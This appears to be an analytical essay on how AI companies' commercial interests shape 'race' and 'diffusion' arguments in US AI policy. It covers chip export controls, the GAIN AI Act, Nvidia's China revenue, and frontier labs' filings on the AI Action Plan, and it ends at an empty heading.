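# Industry Interests Behind "Race" and "Diffusion" Arguments in AI Policy

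## The two arguments and the policies they support

Governments decide which chips AI companies may sell abroad, which laws apply to their products, how quickly they can build data centers, and how much public money goes to research and factories. The companies lobby over these decisions, as other industries do, and in Washington they often present what they want as a matter of national power, usually in relation to China.

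They tend to make one of two arguments. The race argument is that national power depends on having the most capable AI first, so policy should protect and extend the lead. The diffusion argument is that national power depends on how widely a country's AI spreads.

People use "diffusion" to mean two different things. It can mean adoption at home, measured by how many of a country's hospitals, factories and offices use AI, whoever made it. It can also mean market share abroad, measured by how many foreign customers buy the country's chips, cloud services and models instead of a rival's. A country can have one without the other. It could run its economy on imported AI and export none, or supply half the world with chips while its own small businesses barely use the technology. Confusingly, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule restricted exports.

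### The case for a lead

Both framings have serious defenders who don't sell AI products. The race framing has roots in the older "leading sector" theory of how great powers rise. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* includes the political scientist Daniel Drezner's summary of the theory, which is that great powers have historically become dominant through a near-monopoly on innovation in the leading industries of their time.

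An early official version of the race argument came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI). Congress set up the Commission through the 2019 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual US defense bill, and its members approved their final report in March 2021, according to Defense One's *US Unprepared for AI Competition with China, Commission Finds* (2021). NSCAI's *Final Report* warned that China could overtake the United States as world leader in AI within a decade if trends did not change. The Commission wanted the country to stay at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips. It also wanted non-defense spending on AI research to double each year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. Finally, it wanted the United States to coordinate with allies on export controls for chipmaking equipment. Export controls require a government licence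 for sales of technology to certain countries or buyers, or forbid those sales.

The Commission's chair was Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and its vice chair was Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary. In their *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, they estimated that reviving American chip factories would cost perhaps $35 billion, and they expected hundreds of billions in federal spending in the years ahead. The Commission explains the urgency at the end of the report's summary, where it asserts that advances in AI build on themselves and favor whoever moves first. If that is right, a small lead now becomes a large one later, and a country that falls behind may not be able to catch up.

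The industry was well represented on the Commission. Congressional committee leaders and cabinet secretaries nominated most of the 15 members, as NSCAI's list shows. Their choices included Andy Jassy, then head of Amazon's cloud business; Safra Catz, chief executive of Oracle; Eric Horvitz of Microsoft; and Andrew Moore of Google. All four companies sell cloud computing, and the Commission recommended a national research infrastructure that included it.

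Schmidt's position drew the most criticism. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote to the defense secretary about it in December 2022. Schmidt and his business partners had invested more than $2 billion in AI companies, according to her office's *Senator Warren Questions DoD on Former Google CEO's Conflicts of Interest* (2022), and the Senate's version of the NDAA had provided $75 million to carry out the Commission's recommendations. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, says the government withheld all 38 pages of Schmidt's conflict-of-interest disclosure from public-records requests. Warren relied on press reports and alleged an appearance of conflict, but she did not show that the investments shaped the report. Other commissioners came from universities and a NASA laboratory, and Schmidt and Work described a consensus on the critical points. The report is serious work, but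 readers cannot assume it is disinterested.

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, is a clearer example. *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), the prepared text of a September speech, describes an older policy of staying only "a couple of generations ahead" of competitors in certain key technologies. Sullivan called that policy out of date and said "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible." That sentence refers to foundational technologies "such as advanced logic and memory chips", which process and store data. It does not mention AI models, although Sullivan had earlier listed AI among the computing technologies in which he considered leadership a national security imperative.

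The change of target affects which chip sales are acceptable. If the aim is to stay two generations ahead, a company can sell older chips to China as long as the newest ones keep improving, but if it is the largest possible lead, any sale that helps China catch up needs a justification. Sullivan was not selling chips, but his audience was less neutral. He was addressing a summit of the Special Competitive Studies Project, which, according to EPIC, Schmidt, Work and the Commission's executive director had formed with money from Schmidt's fund.

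### The case for adoption

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks the leading-sector theory gets history wrong. His book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) concerns general-purpose technologies, such as electricity or computers, which nearly every part of an economy can use. China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding* (2024) summarizes his argument that no single country can easily corner all the innovations in a technology this broad. The gains come when ordinary firms across many sectors change how they work, which raises productivity and, in turn, drives long-term growth and economic power. The outcome therefore depends on how well a country spreads the technology through its own economy. Ding thinks this depends heavily on education and training that produce many competent engineers, and less on a few brilliant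 inventors.

Ding uses Japan as a cautionary case. In the late twentieth century, many American commentators feared Japan's lead in semiconductors and consumer electronics. Ding finds that Japanese productivity kept pace with American productivity in the industries that made information technology. But Japan fell far behind in the industries that used it intensively, and its overall productivity growth stalled in the 1990s. Ding draws a similar lesson from the Soviet Union, which could pioneer inventions but lacked the decentralized markets to spread them.

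Ding's evidence comes from three industrial revolutions, so its relevance depends on whether AI will behave like earlier technologies. The two sides disagree about this. NSCAI wrote that AI is "not even comparable" to a general-purpose technology like electricity, though the same paragraph uses Edison's description of electricity to explain AI. If AI advances feed further advances quickly enough, the leader may pull away before slower adopters can benefit from copying. Otherwise, Ding's pattern is the better guide. NSCAI also considered adoption. Its chapter *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation* links world leadership to having the most resilient and productive economic base, which is close to Ding's view.

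It is also unclear who is ahead on adoption. *The Need for Consumer-Focused Domestic AI Diffusion* (Culbreth, 2026) quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who describes China as "running a different kind of race", one for widespread use. But CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* points out that surveys comparing AI adoption in the two countries give contradictory results, depending on who conducts them and what they count.

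Ding's theory is about how a country uses technology within its own borders, so it doesn't directly support the claim that America grows stronger by selling more AI abroad. David Sacks made a separate argument for that claim as White House AI and crypto czar. *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026) reports his view that it is better for Chinese AI systems to run on American chips, which leaves Washington with leverage, than for China to have a reason to build its own. That argument is about dependence and market share, so speakers who cite Ding in support of it are citing a theory about a different subject.

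### Who makes what

The policies in dispute act on different parts of a supply chain, which has four main layers.

- Chipmaking tools are the machines that manufacture chips. American, Japanese and Dutch companies control their production. The best known is ASML of the Netherlands, which makes the lithography equipment that prints circuits.
- Chips for AI come mostly from American designers such as Nvidia and AMD, while partners such as TSMC in Taiwan do the manufacturing.
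- Cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, fill data centers with these chips and rent out the computing power.
- Models come from frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

Chips are needed both for training, the heavy computation that produces a model, and for inference, the continuing work of running it for users. A country short of chips therefore has trouble both building advanced models and using them widely. The industry and the government use the term "American AI stack" to mean US chips, cloud services, models and applications sold together abroad.

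A policy can help one layer of the AI industry and hurt another. Khawam observes that chipmakers profit from sales to China, while American AI developers compete with the Chinese firms that would receive the chips. Some companies, such as Google, also work in more than one layer.

### The decisions at stake

Besides export controls, the main policy choices concern preemption, public money, data center permits and export promotion. Preemption is when a federal law or policy overrides state laws on the same subject. Export promotion is the help a government gives its companies to sell abroad, such as diplomacy, finance or faster licences.

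| Policy | Who decides | What the race framing tends to favor | What the diffusion framing tends to favor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Commerce Department, under White House direction and laws from Congress | Tight limits on chips and tools for rivals | For market share, looser limits; for adoption at home, no clear position |
| Preemption | Mainly Congress; the White House can press for it and challenge state laws in court | Fewer state rules that might slow the labs | One national set of rules, so that products spread faster |
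| Public money | Congress provides it and agencies award it | Research and chip factories | Training and help for ordinary firms to adopt AI |
| Data-center permits | Federal, state and local authorities | Faster approval, for training larger models | Faster approval, for serving more users |
| Export promotion | White House and federal agencies, with funds and powers from Congress | Sales to allies, with safeguards | Wide sales of the American AI stack |

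The executive branch usually moves first on exports. In April 2025 the Trump administration announced a ban on selling Nvidia's H20 chip to China, which it reversed a few months later. In December it said it would permit sales of the far more powerful H200. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which writes the detailed rules, followed in January 2026 by reviewing licence applications for such chips case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. None of these steps needed a vote in Congress.

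Congress still has the underlying authority over exports, because the Constitution gives it the power to regulate foreign commerce and the president controls exports under statutes that Congress wrote. Blocking a single sale is hard because the president can veto the resolution. Khawam counts roughly 300 resolutions against arms sales under a comparable process, none of which stopped a sale. Changing the law is more promising, and Congress often uses the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) to do it because that bill always passes. The fiscal 1999 act, for example, reclassified commercial satellites as defense articles and moved control of their export from the Commerce Department to the State Department. In September 2026, new chip-export bills were attached to a pending NDAA, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

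### Why neither framing settles the policy

The table shows tendencies, and a speaker can accept either framing and reach the opposite policy, as the dispute over the 2026 bills shows. Senate Minority Leader Chuck Schumer, who wanted tighter controls, accused President Trump of handing China the technology to win the AI race. Roll Call reported that industry groups opposed the bills, arguing that they would hand AI supremacy to competitors. Both sides assumed that America must stay ahead, but they disagreed about how selling chips, or refusing to sell them, would affect its lead.

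People who believe in an AI race also disagree about safety rules. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who named Chinese dominance as the greatest risk of AI in an essay against safety regulation. The National Security Commission also believed in the race and rejected a global ban on autonomous weapons, yet it asked for more testing of military AI, international standards for autonomous weapons, and a public commitment that only humans may authorize the use of nuclear weapons. One reason it gave was that commanders will not use systems that fail unpredictably, and Congress will not pay for them. Similarly, in a later interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Sullivan described the Biden administration's approach as competing hard while using intensive diplomacy to keep the competition from becoming a conflict.

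A diffusion argument can likewise support limits on sales to rivals. Ding does not use it that way, and criticizes American chip controls for resting on the idea that a country can monopolize innovation. But if broad adoption decides which country grows stronger, as Ding argues, withholding American chips might hold China back by slowing adoption there. Chinese firms need chips to run AI across their economy, and Khawam reports that China cannot make enough of them. However, scarcity also gives Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei customers and a reason to improve, so the limits may defeat themselves in time. Determining which effect is larger, and how soon, requires evidence that neither framing provides. A country can also pursue market share while limiting sales to rivals. One of the 2026 bills would combine limits on China with easier exports by American cloud companies to other countries.

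For a reader faced with a company's appeal to the national interest, it helps to leave motive until after the claim itself is clear. Someone who starts with motive will be tempted to stop there, and an interested party can be right. A sensible order is:

1. What exact decision does the speaker want, and who has the power to make it? "American leadership" is not a decision, whereas a licence to sell a particular chip to China is.
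2. Does the argument depend on having a lead, on adoption at home or on market share abroad?
3. Which factual claims connect that argument to the decision, and how could someone check them?
4. What would the speaker gain or lose from the decision, and in which layer of the supply chain?
5. Would the speaker probably have made the same claim if it were false?
6. What do people without that stake find when they examine the same facts?
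7. Did the advocacy reach the people who decided, and did they do anything they would not have done anyway?

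## Working out what each company stands to gain

It helps to read a company's accounts before its arguments, because the reader can then write down which side the company ought to take and check that prediction against the side it takes. A reader who starts with the arguments will usually find a motive to fit them.

Companies with shares on American stock exchanges file regular reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Revenue by product and region shows what a company sells and where, and purchase commitments show what it needs to buy. The "Risk Factors" section lists government decisions that could hurt the business. It is less trustworthy than the figures because lawyers write it partly to protect the company from shareholder lawsuits, and it can also serve as advocacy. Private companies publish much less, so their partners' filings are sometimes the best source on them.

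### Nvidia's sales in China

How large Nvidia's China revenue appears depends heavily on which figure one uses. In the year to January 2025, customers headquartered in China or Hong Kong accounted for $25.0 billion of its $130.5 billion in revenue, or 19%. The next year they accounted for $19.7 billion of $215.9 billion, or 9%, according to Nvidia's *Segment Information*. In the quarter to July 26, 2026, their share was 8%, or $7.9 billion of $96.2 billion, according to the company's quarterly filing (Nvidia, 2026).

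Most of that money did not come from AI chips shipped to China. Nvidia sorts revenue by where the customer is headquartered, but the goods may go to another country. It also ships gaming and workstation chips to China that the controls don't cover. Data-center chips shipped to China made up less than 1% of its $89.0 billion data-center revenue that quarter. Sorting by billing address also changes the total. For the quarter to July 2025, Fortune (2025) reported $2.8 billion from customers billed in China, while the figure by headquarters is $4.0 billion.

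None of these figures shows what Nvidia would gain from a licence, because that depends on sales it is not making. A better guide is an estimate from its finance chief, Colette Kress, reported by Fortune in August 2025. She said the H20, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market, could bring in as much as $5 billion in a quarter if geopolitical issues eased. That was about a tenth of the company's quarterly revenue at the time.

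In February 2026 Washington began licensing sales of small amounts of the more powerful H200, but the Chinese government restricted purchases. Nvidia reports that it shipped only a fraction of what it was allowed to, took a $0.4 billion charge for surplus stock and orders, and could not pass on a 25% tariff to its customers. It forecasts $130 billion in revenue for the quarter to January 2027, assuming none from data-center computing in China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

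A looser American rule might therefore earn Nvidia little in the short run, but the company has a longer-term reason to want one. It argues that its absence from China has helped competitors gain customers and software developers, and that they can use these to challenge it worldwide. If so, Nvidia has much more at stake in China than its present sales there.

Toolmakers have a different interest from Nvidia, which gains when Chinese companies buy its chips. ASML, which made more than a third of its 2024 sales in China, gains when those companies build their own chip factories instead.

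### A table of interests

Most of the predictions below follow from two rules. A company wants to be free to sell its product anywhere, and it wants whatever it buys to be plentiful and cheap. The last four columns are inferences from the business, not positions the companies have announced. Open-weight models, in the second-to-last row, are models anyone can download and run.

| Kind of company | Sells | Buys | Sales in China and elsewhere abroad | Chip sales to China | Exports to allies | Preemption | Subsidies |
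|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip designer (Nvidia, AMD) | AI chips and networking | Factory capacity, memory | China 8% of Nvidia's revenue by customer headquarters, but under 1% of data-center revenue by shipment | For | For, with few conditions | Mildly for | For chip factories and customers' data centers |
| Toolmaker (ASML) | Machines for making chips | Precision parts | China over a third of sales in 2024; large sales in Taiwan and South Korea | Divided: they may reduce Chinese demand for tools | For | Little stake | For chip factories |
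| Cloud company (Amazon, Microsoft) | Rented computing | Chips, power, land | Works through local partners in China; large sales elsewhere | Against while chips are scarce | For, especially if it runs the data center | For | For data centers and power |
| Standalone frontier lab (OpenAI, Anthropic) | Access to models | Computing, much of it rented | Does not offer its models in China; sells widely elsewhere | Against | For | For, unless the federal rule is stricter | For data centers and research |
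| Company that does all three (Google) | Advertising, cloud services, models, use of its own chips | Factory capacity, some Nvidia chips, power | No cloud business in China; large sales elsewhere | Mildly against | For | For | For power and research |
| Open-weight publisher (Meta) | Advertising; gives models away | Chips, power | Sells to Chinese advertisers; users in most other countries | Mildly against | Mildly for | Strongly for | For data centers and power |
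| Venture investor | Stakes in start-ups | Early shares in them | Depends on its holdings | Depends on its holdings | For | Strongly for | For start-ups |

The companies barely differ in the preemption and subsidy columns. Almost all of them would rather follow one set of federal rules than fifty sets of state rules, and few turn down subsidies. Open-weight publishers have an extra reason to want preemption. They cannot control what people do with a model once it has been downloaded, so they may fear state liability laws more than other companies do. The prediction that a company will want preemption is weaker for big companies, because they can afford compliance costs that would put smaller rivals out of business.

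Chip sales to China divide the industry more sharply, mainly because of the cloud companies. Amazon, Microsoft and Google's parent, Alphabet, dominate a $600 billion cloud market, according to *How to Regulate the Cloud* (2025). The largest data-center operators, which Nvidia calls "hyperscale", spent $60.1 billion with it in the quarter to October 2026, about half of its announced revenue of $115.8 billion. But these companies have little of their own to sell in China. Introl's *Remote Access Security Act* notes that Amazon and Microsoft offer cloud services there through local partners and that Google Cloud has no presence. For them, a Chinese company buying Nvidia chips is mostly a competitor for supply.

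They still want to sell their services in other countries. In July 2025 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the United States could become the "world's leading exporter" of AI services if burdensome export controls did not get in the way, as reported in Export Compliance Daily's *Microsoft President Hopes US Builds on AI Chip Deal With UAE* (2025). He cited as a model a deal with the United Arab Emirates in which American companies work with local partners in secure data centers. Even so, Microsoft did not oppose the new chip controls in a bill introduced that autumn.

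### The GAIN AI Act

On September 2, 2025, Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Elizabeth Warren submitted the Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence Act, or GAIN AI Act, as an amendment to that year's NDAA. *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), the text in the Congressional Record, asserted that demand for advanced AI chips far exceeded supply and that Americans were waiting months for them. The amendment would have required a licence to export such chips anywhere except to listed groups of countries. American buyers would have had priority over buyers in embargoed countries and certain others.

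The Senate passed its defense bill with a version of the Act on October 9, but the House bill had no equivalent. Supporters then introduced the Act as a standalone bill. John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi sponsored the House version, the *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), on October 31. Banks introduced the Senate version on November 6 with five cosponsors, including Warren, Schumer and the Republican Tom Cotton.

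The later Senate text applied to data-center chips for customers in China and other countries of concern, or with headquarters or a parent company there. Under the U.S. Senate's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), a company that wanted to make such a sale had to:

1. Give public notice and allow Americans at least 15 business days to ask for the chips.
2. Give preference to any American who asked for all or part of the order and took real steps to complete the purchase within another 15 business days.
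3. Certify that it had no backlog of American orders, and could foresee neither a backlog nor a cut in production capacity for Americans over the year after the export.
4. Certify that it was not offering foreigners better prices or terms.

If the company did not certify all this, the Commerce Department had to refuse the licence. The thresholds also covered some of the less powerful chips made for China, such as the H20.

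The November text also contained an exemption that the September amendment lacked. A "trusted United States person" could send chips to any country not of concern without the usual licence, as long as it still owned and controlled them once they were running. To qualify, a company had to meet security standards and undergo yearly checks. It could not place most of its computing power outside the United States, and owners from countries of concern could hold no more than 10% of the company. A big American cloud company could meet those terms far more easily than a foreign one or a small start-up.

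Another clause exempted from the priority rules any chips that a company designs and makes only for internal use. Google, Amazon and Microsoft all design AI chips. The bill did not define "internal use", so it was unclear whether the clause would cover chips that a company keeps in its own data centers and rents to customers.

Cloud companies thus stood to get first access to scarce chips and easier exports of their own services. The exemption had a precedent in the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration dropped before it took effect. According to SemiAnalysis (2025), a chip-industry newsletter, that rule would arguably also have streamlined access abroad for Microsoft, Google and Amazon.

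### Who supported it and who didn't

In mid-November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Microsoft publicly supported the bill, that officials at Amazon's cloud unit had privately told Senate staff they did too, and that Anthropic also backed it. Google and Meta had taken no position. These details come from Reuters' *Amazon, Microsoft back effort to restrict Nvidia’s exports to China*, which summarized the Journal's story but could not immediately verify it. investingLive (2025), a financial news site, reported that the three backers favored the exemption for trusted companies.

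Nvidia opposed the Gain AI Act. Gizmodo's *Nvidia Is Not Happy With the Gain AI Act, Says As Much* quotes a company spokesperson as saying, "We never deprive American customers in order to serve the rest of the world." The company said the bill would restrict competition worldwide to solve a problem that did not exist. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued that chips were in short supply, so every advanced chip sold abroad was one the United States could not use.

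The evidence from 2025 on whether chips were scarce is mixed. In July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said there were more than enough chips for the next couple of years. He worked for an administration that opposed limits of this kind, but Microsoft and Amazon executives told investors something similar in October. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said the company had been short of space or power rather than chips. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, thought power might be the bottleneck, though he expected it could shift to chips at some point.

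Those remarks appear in Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025), and they make the motive in the table less certain. If Microsoft and Amazon had enough chips, priority access to more was less valuable to them, at least in the short term. They may have supported the bill to protect against a later shortage, or because the exemption mattered more to them. Nvidia was reporting supply constraints by August 2026, which makes protecting against a shortage look sensible in hindsight but doesn't prove there was one in 2025.

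Brookings makes a broader case against the Act. Chinese buyers would know that an American could take any deal away from them, so they would offer less or go elsewhere. Public notices would tell foreign chipmakers about pending sales. The terms "backlog" and "reasonably foresee" were vague enough for regulators to second-guess an honest seller. A company that left China to avoid the trouble would give up a huge market to its competitors.

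The complaint about public notices fits the September amendment better than the November bill. The amendment required sellers to give the price and quantity in their notice, while the bill explicitly exempted them from publicly disclosing customers' names, contract terms, delivery schedules or prices. A notice would still reveal that a sale was planned, so the complaint still has some force. The warning about vague terms is stronger, since the bill left much of the detail to later regulations. Brookings discloses that Amazon and Microsoft are among its donors, but that is a poor reason to dismiss its commentary, which opposed a bill both companies supported.

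CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness*, by the trade lawyer Thomas Howell, adds that the Act was protectionist because it favored American buyers even for less advanced chips that in his view posed no security threat. That is a fair description, since the Act's priority rule kept chips from China only if an American buyer wanted them. Supporters could answer that strengthening American buyers is itself a way to stay ahead.

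Nvidia's disclosed lobbying spending came to about $3.5 million, according to Particle.news' *Microsoft and Amazon Line Up Behind GAIN AI Act*. American lobbying reports do not break spending down by bill, so they don't show how much went toward the GAIN AI Act. Even the full amount is less than 0.1% of the $5 billion in possible H20 sales in a single quarter.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, went to Washington on December 3, and within days lawmakers had left the Act out of the defense bill. *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight*, a Bloomberg story in Transport Topics from just before the bill's text came out, called the omission a major win for Nvidia and a loss for Microsoft and Amazon. But the White House had also lobbied against the measure, and the House had never passed it, so the outcome doesn't show how much Nvidia's lobbying mattered. Banks and Warren introduced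 another export bill in April 2026.

### How the predictions held up

| Company | Prediction for the Act | Reported position | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Against | Against | Correct |
| Microsoft | For | For, publicly | Correct |
| Amazon | For | Its cloud unit for, privately | Correct |
| Anthropic | For | For | Correct |
| Google | Mildly for | No position | Unclear |
| Meta | Mildly for | No position | Probably wrong |

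Google designs its own chips, so it needed priority access to Nvidia's less than Microsoft did. Its silence may reflect this weaker interest, but companies stay silent for many reasons. Meta's silence is harder to explain because it buys large numbers of chips and stood to gain from priority. Perhaps it did not want to annoy a supplier or the White House. It may also have thought it would get its chips anyway.

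The results also show that cloud companies have interests on both sides of the debate. The common shorthand, in which labs talk about the race while chip and cloud companies talk about diffusion, fits Anthropic and Nvidia well enough but not cloud companies. Microsoft wants market share and light controls when it sells computing abroad, but as a chip buyer it wants to get chips before its rivals do. Smith's speech in July and Microsoft's support for the Act in the autumn may look inconsistent, but each fits one of these interests.

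### How this step goes wrong

Some companies in the table own parts of others. Amazon and Google are major investors in Anthropic, and Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI. Amazon's and Anthropic's support for the Act is therefore not quite independent.

Nvidia has invested especially widely. By July 2026 it held $99 billion in equity investments and had committed another $25 billion, some of it to AI model makers. Nvidia reports $23.7 billion in gains on equity securities for the first half of its fiscal year, about a sixth of its pre-tax profit. It has also promised some smaller cloud companies that it will rent computing power they cannot sell to others, a commitment worth $36 billion.

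In its largest guarantee, Nvidia agreed in August 2026 to cover up to $105 billion of lease and power payments for a data-center campus in Ohio if OpenAI defaults. In return, the site will use Nvidia's equipment almost exclusively. The guarantees take effect in stages, with the first expected in fiscal 2029. A state law or permit dispute that hurt OpenAI could therefore cost Nvidia money too, so the preemption column should probably show a stronger interest for Nvidia than its chip sales alone suggest.

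Nvidia also has a growing stake in open-weight models. It has agreed to buy Hugging Face, a platform for sharing them, according to secwatch.observer. In its August filing, Nvidia warned that restrictions on applications built on Chinese open models like DeepSeek could harm its business, because those applications run on its chips. The same Chinese models compete with American labs that sell access to their own models. Nvidia's investments give it a reason to want those labs to do well, but its chip business gains from their Chinese rivals. The accounts don't show which interest would matter more to Nvidia in a given dispute.

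A company's divisions may want different things from the same policy. The Journal's report concerned officials in Amazon's cloud unit, but Amazon also has a team designing AI chips to compete with Nvidia's and a retail business that may have no stake in the Act. Google's cloud, chip and advertising businesses could disagree as well, and a company may stay silent in that case. What a company says about its chip supply may also depend on the speaker and audience, since a finance chief has a reason to assure investors that the company has enough chips, and a lobbyist seeking priority has a reason to stress shortages.

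**Fitting a motive after the fact.** If Microsoft had opposed the Act, its opposition would have been easy to explain. It depends on Nvidia for chips and offers cloud services in China through a partner, and its president had just criticized burdensome controls. A method that can explain either outcome can't predict which one will occur. The explanations above for Meta's silence have the same weakness.

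The remedy is to write down three things before looking up what the company said: the expected position, how strong the interest is, and what would count as a wrong prediction. The four correct predictions above are weaker evidence than they seem, because anyone filling in the table now can already know which positions the companies took. A bill the companies haven't yet commented on would be a fairer test.

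## How frontier labs argue from competition with China

Filings to government agencies are useful for studying companies' arguments because companies have to say in them what they want. Early in 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public what should go into a national AI Action Plan. It received 8,755 comments, according to the law firm Mintz (2025), and several of the largest AI companies sent one.

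In such a filing, a company makes a claim about the world, for example that China is catching up, and asks officials to do something. Companies often leave out the inference that connects the claim to the request. A reader can test that inference by replacing the request with its opposite. If the claim supports the opposite just as well, the argument depends on something other than China, and the reader should look for it.

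### OpenAI's requests

Chris Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, signed the company's filing on March 13. His main premise was that the Chinese Communist Party is determined to overtake the United States in AI by 2030. As evidence, he cited DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had released a strong model called R1 in January. Lehane considered R1 at best equal to several American models, but he took it as a sign that the American lead "is not wide and is narrowing". He also described DeepSeek as state-subsidized and state-controlled, without giving evidence for either claim.

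Lehane argued that China has advantages of its own, such as the state's ability to direct money, energy and data quickly. He also argued that Chinese developers benefit from the laws of democracies, because American states' AI laws are easier to enforce against domestic companies and copyright limits what American companies can train on. These legal arguments connect competition with China to disputes OpenAI already had at home.

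The filing's first request is for relief from state laws. Companies that took part in "purely voluntary" work with the Commerce Department on testing and national security would get liability protections, including preemption of state rules on the security of frontier models. Lehane's example was SB 1047, a California safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed in 2024.

If state laws would slow the labs down, competition with China gives some support to a single national rule, but not to a voluntary one, since a binding federal law would also end the patchwork of state laws. Competition may even favor stricter rules, because a Chinese agency in a hurry could steal an American model, and SB 1047 would have required developers to guard against theft. Lehane also cited 781 AI bills proposed in the states that year, but that count includes AI bills of every kind, and legislatures pass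 only a fraction of them. The preemption he wanted covered only frontier model security.

OpenAI's copyright request concerned fair use, the American doctrine that allows some copying without permission. If Chinese developers can use any data and American companies lose fair use, Lehane wrote, "the race for AI is effectively over." If he is right that more data makes better models and that Chinese companies will ignore copyright, then American labs need access to the data, but it doesn't follow that they should get it free. Congress could let labs use any published work for a set fee, as it already lets musicians record cover versions.

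In *Copyright and the AI Action Plan*, the law professor Matthew Sag (2025) makes a better case for the labs. He notes that Meta trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, the word fragments that models process, and he thinks licensing is impractical on that scale. He also expects that if American law became too strict, companies would train their models in friendlier countries and still use them in the United States. His argument about licensing is weaker against a fee set by law than against deals negotiated one by one. His argument about training abroad would apply even if China had no AI industry.

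Rights holders cited DeepSeek to ask for the opposite. News/Media Alliance (2025), which represents publishers, pointed to OpenAI's suspicion that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, and asked the government to respect intellectual property. Vermillio, a company that helps rights holders control the use of their work, drew the same conclusion in its *2025 AI Action Plan* and asked that labs get creators' agreement before training. Copying a chatbot's answers and copying a novel raise different legal questions, but it is odd to complain that China does not respect American intellectual property and then conclude that American labs should owe authors less.

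On infrastructure, Lehane wanted exemptions from environmental review, a national program of power lines and pipelines, and priority for data centers in buying turbines and transformers. He also backed tax credits, loans, and government guarantees and purchase commitments. China's ability to build quickly is a reason to speed up permits, but a weaker reason to spend public money, because Lehane himself wrote that hundreds of billions of dollars were waiting to be invested in AI projects. If so, money is not the main shortage, and a guarantee mostly shifts risk from investors to taxpayers. He added that newcomers find it hard to raise capital against the big cloud companies, which may be true but concerns competition between American companies rather than with China.

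The export section of OpenAI's proposal uses both the "race" and "diffusion" arguments. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule sorted countries into three tiers. OpenAI wanted to keep the tiers, but move many more countries into the top one and drop the national caps on computing power. OpenAI's Chris Lehane called this "winning diffusion", meaning market share abroad. He also wanted to keep strict controls on China and perhaps extend them. Competition with China directly supports those controls. For other countries, it could justify either looser or tighter controls, since a country that can't buy American chips may turn to Huawei, while one that can buy them freely may pass them on to China.

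Lehane also proposed coordinated bans on Huawei chips. He suggested that data centers in friendly countries might have to exclude Chinese equipment, as well as Chinese models that violate privacy and create security risks. The premise fits well here, at least for power grids and other sensitive uses, because Beijing could order a Chinese company to tamper with its model. The privacy worry is narrower than Lehane made it sound. People who use DeepSeek's app send it their data, but anyone can download R1 and run it on their own machines, which keeps their data there. A ban on both the app and R1 would also remove a free competitor to OpenAI's products.

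The last request was for faster government adoption. Lehane said federal security approval takes 12 to 18 months, while its commercial equivalent takes one to three. That delay would be worth fixing whatever China did. He suggested that the criteria for the fast track include having one's own model in the top 20 of a recognized ranking, which OpenAI would easily meet but a company reselling others' models would not.

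The whole filing is worth reading because OpenAI's (2025) short summary gives the five themes but leaves out the guarantees and the bans.

### The other filings

Google put less weight on China. *Google calls for weakened copyright and export rules in AI policy proposal* (Wiggers, 2025) reports that the company asked for weak copyright limits on training and for "balanced" export controls that would still let American companies sell abroad. Meta's filing was closer to OpenAI's in tone. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* quotes Meta's warning that export controls on open models would let companies like DeepSeek set the standard for the world. Anthropic (2025) wanted tighter export controls and more federal testing. Microsoft's entry below covers only exports because it comes from Brad Smith's February 2025 public post about the Diffusion Rule.

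| Company | How China figures | Exports | Training data | Other requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | One part of a "global AI competition" | Controls that leave room for sales abroad | Weak copyright limits | A federal law to override state rules; more energy |
| Meta | A rival whose open models could become the standard | No controls on open models | A presidential declaration that training is fair use | Government use of open models |
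| Anthropic | A rival to slow down | Control the H20; tighten rules for middle-tier countries; more money for enforcement | No request | Federal model testing; 50 gigawatts of power; AI throughout the civil service |
| Microsoft | A rival seller in countries that Washington restricts | End caps on middle-tier countries but keep security standards | Not covered | Not covered |

Each company's proposed response to China suits its own business. Platformer notes that Meta did not mention that researchers had used Llama to build applications for the Chinese military, a fact that would support limits on open models.

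The companies disagreed most clearly about the Diffusion Rule's middle tier of countries, where a buyer could order up to 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $40 million, without review. Anthropic thought this encouraged smuggling and wanted a lower limit. Microsoft and OpenAI worried more about losing those countries to Chinese suppliers. All three wanted to beat China, so the disagreement is about how many chips get smuggled and how many customers Huawei could serve, both of which officials can try to measure.

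Anthropic also predicted that training a single leading model would need about five gigawatts of power by 2027, and proposed a national target of 50 additional gigawatts for AI by then. It asked the government to find every task in which federal employees handle text, images, audio or video and add AI to it. Anthropic sells AI to the government, and this request for federal adoption may be the most commercially ambitious in any of the filings.

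### Altman's change of position

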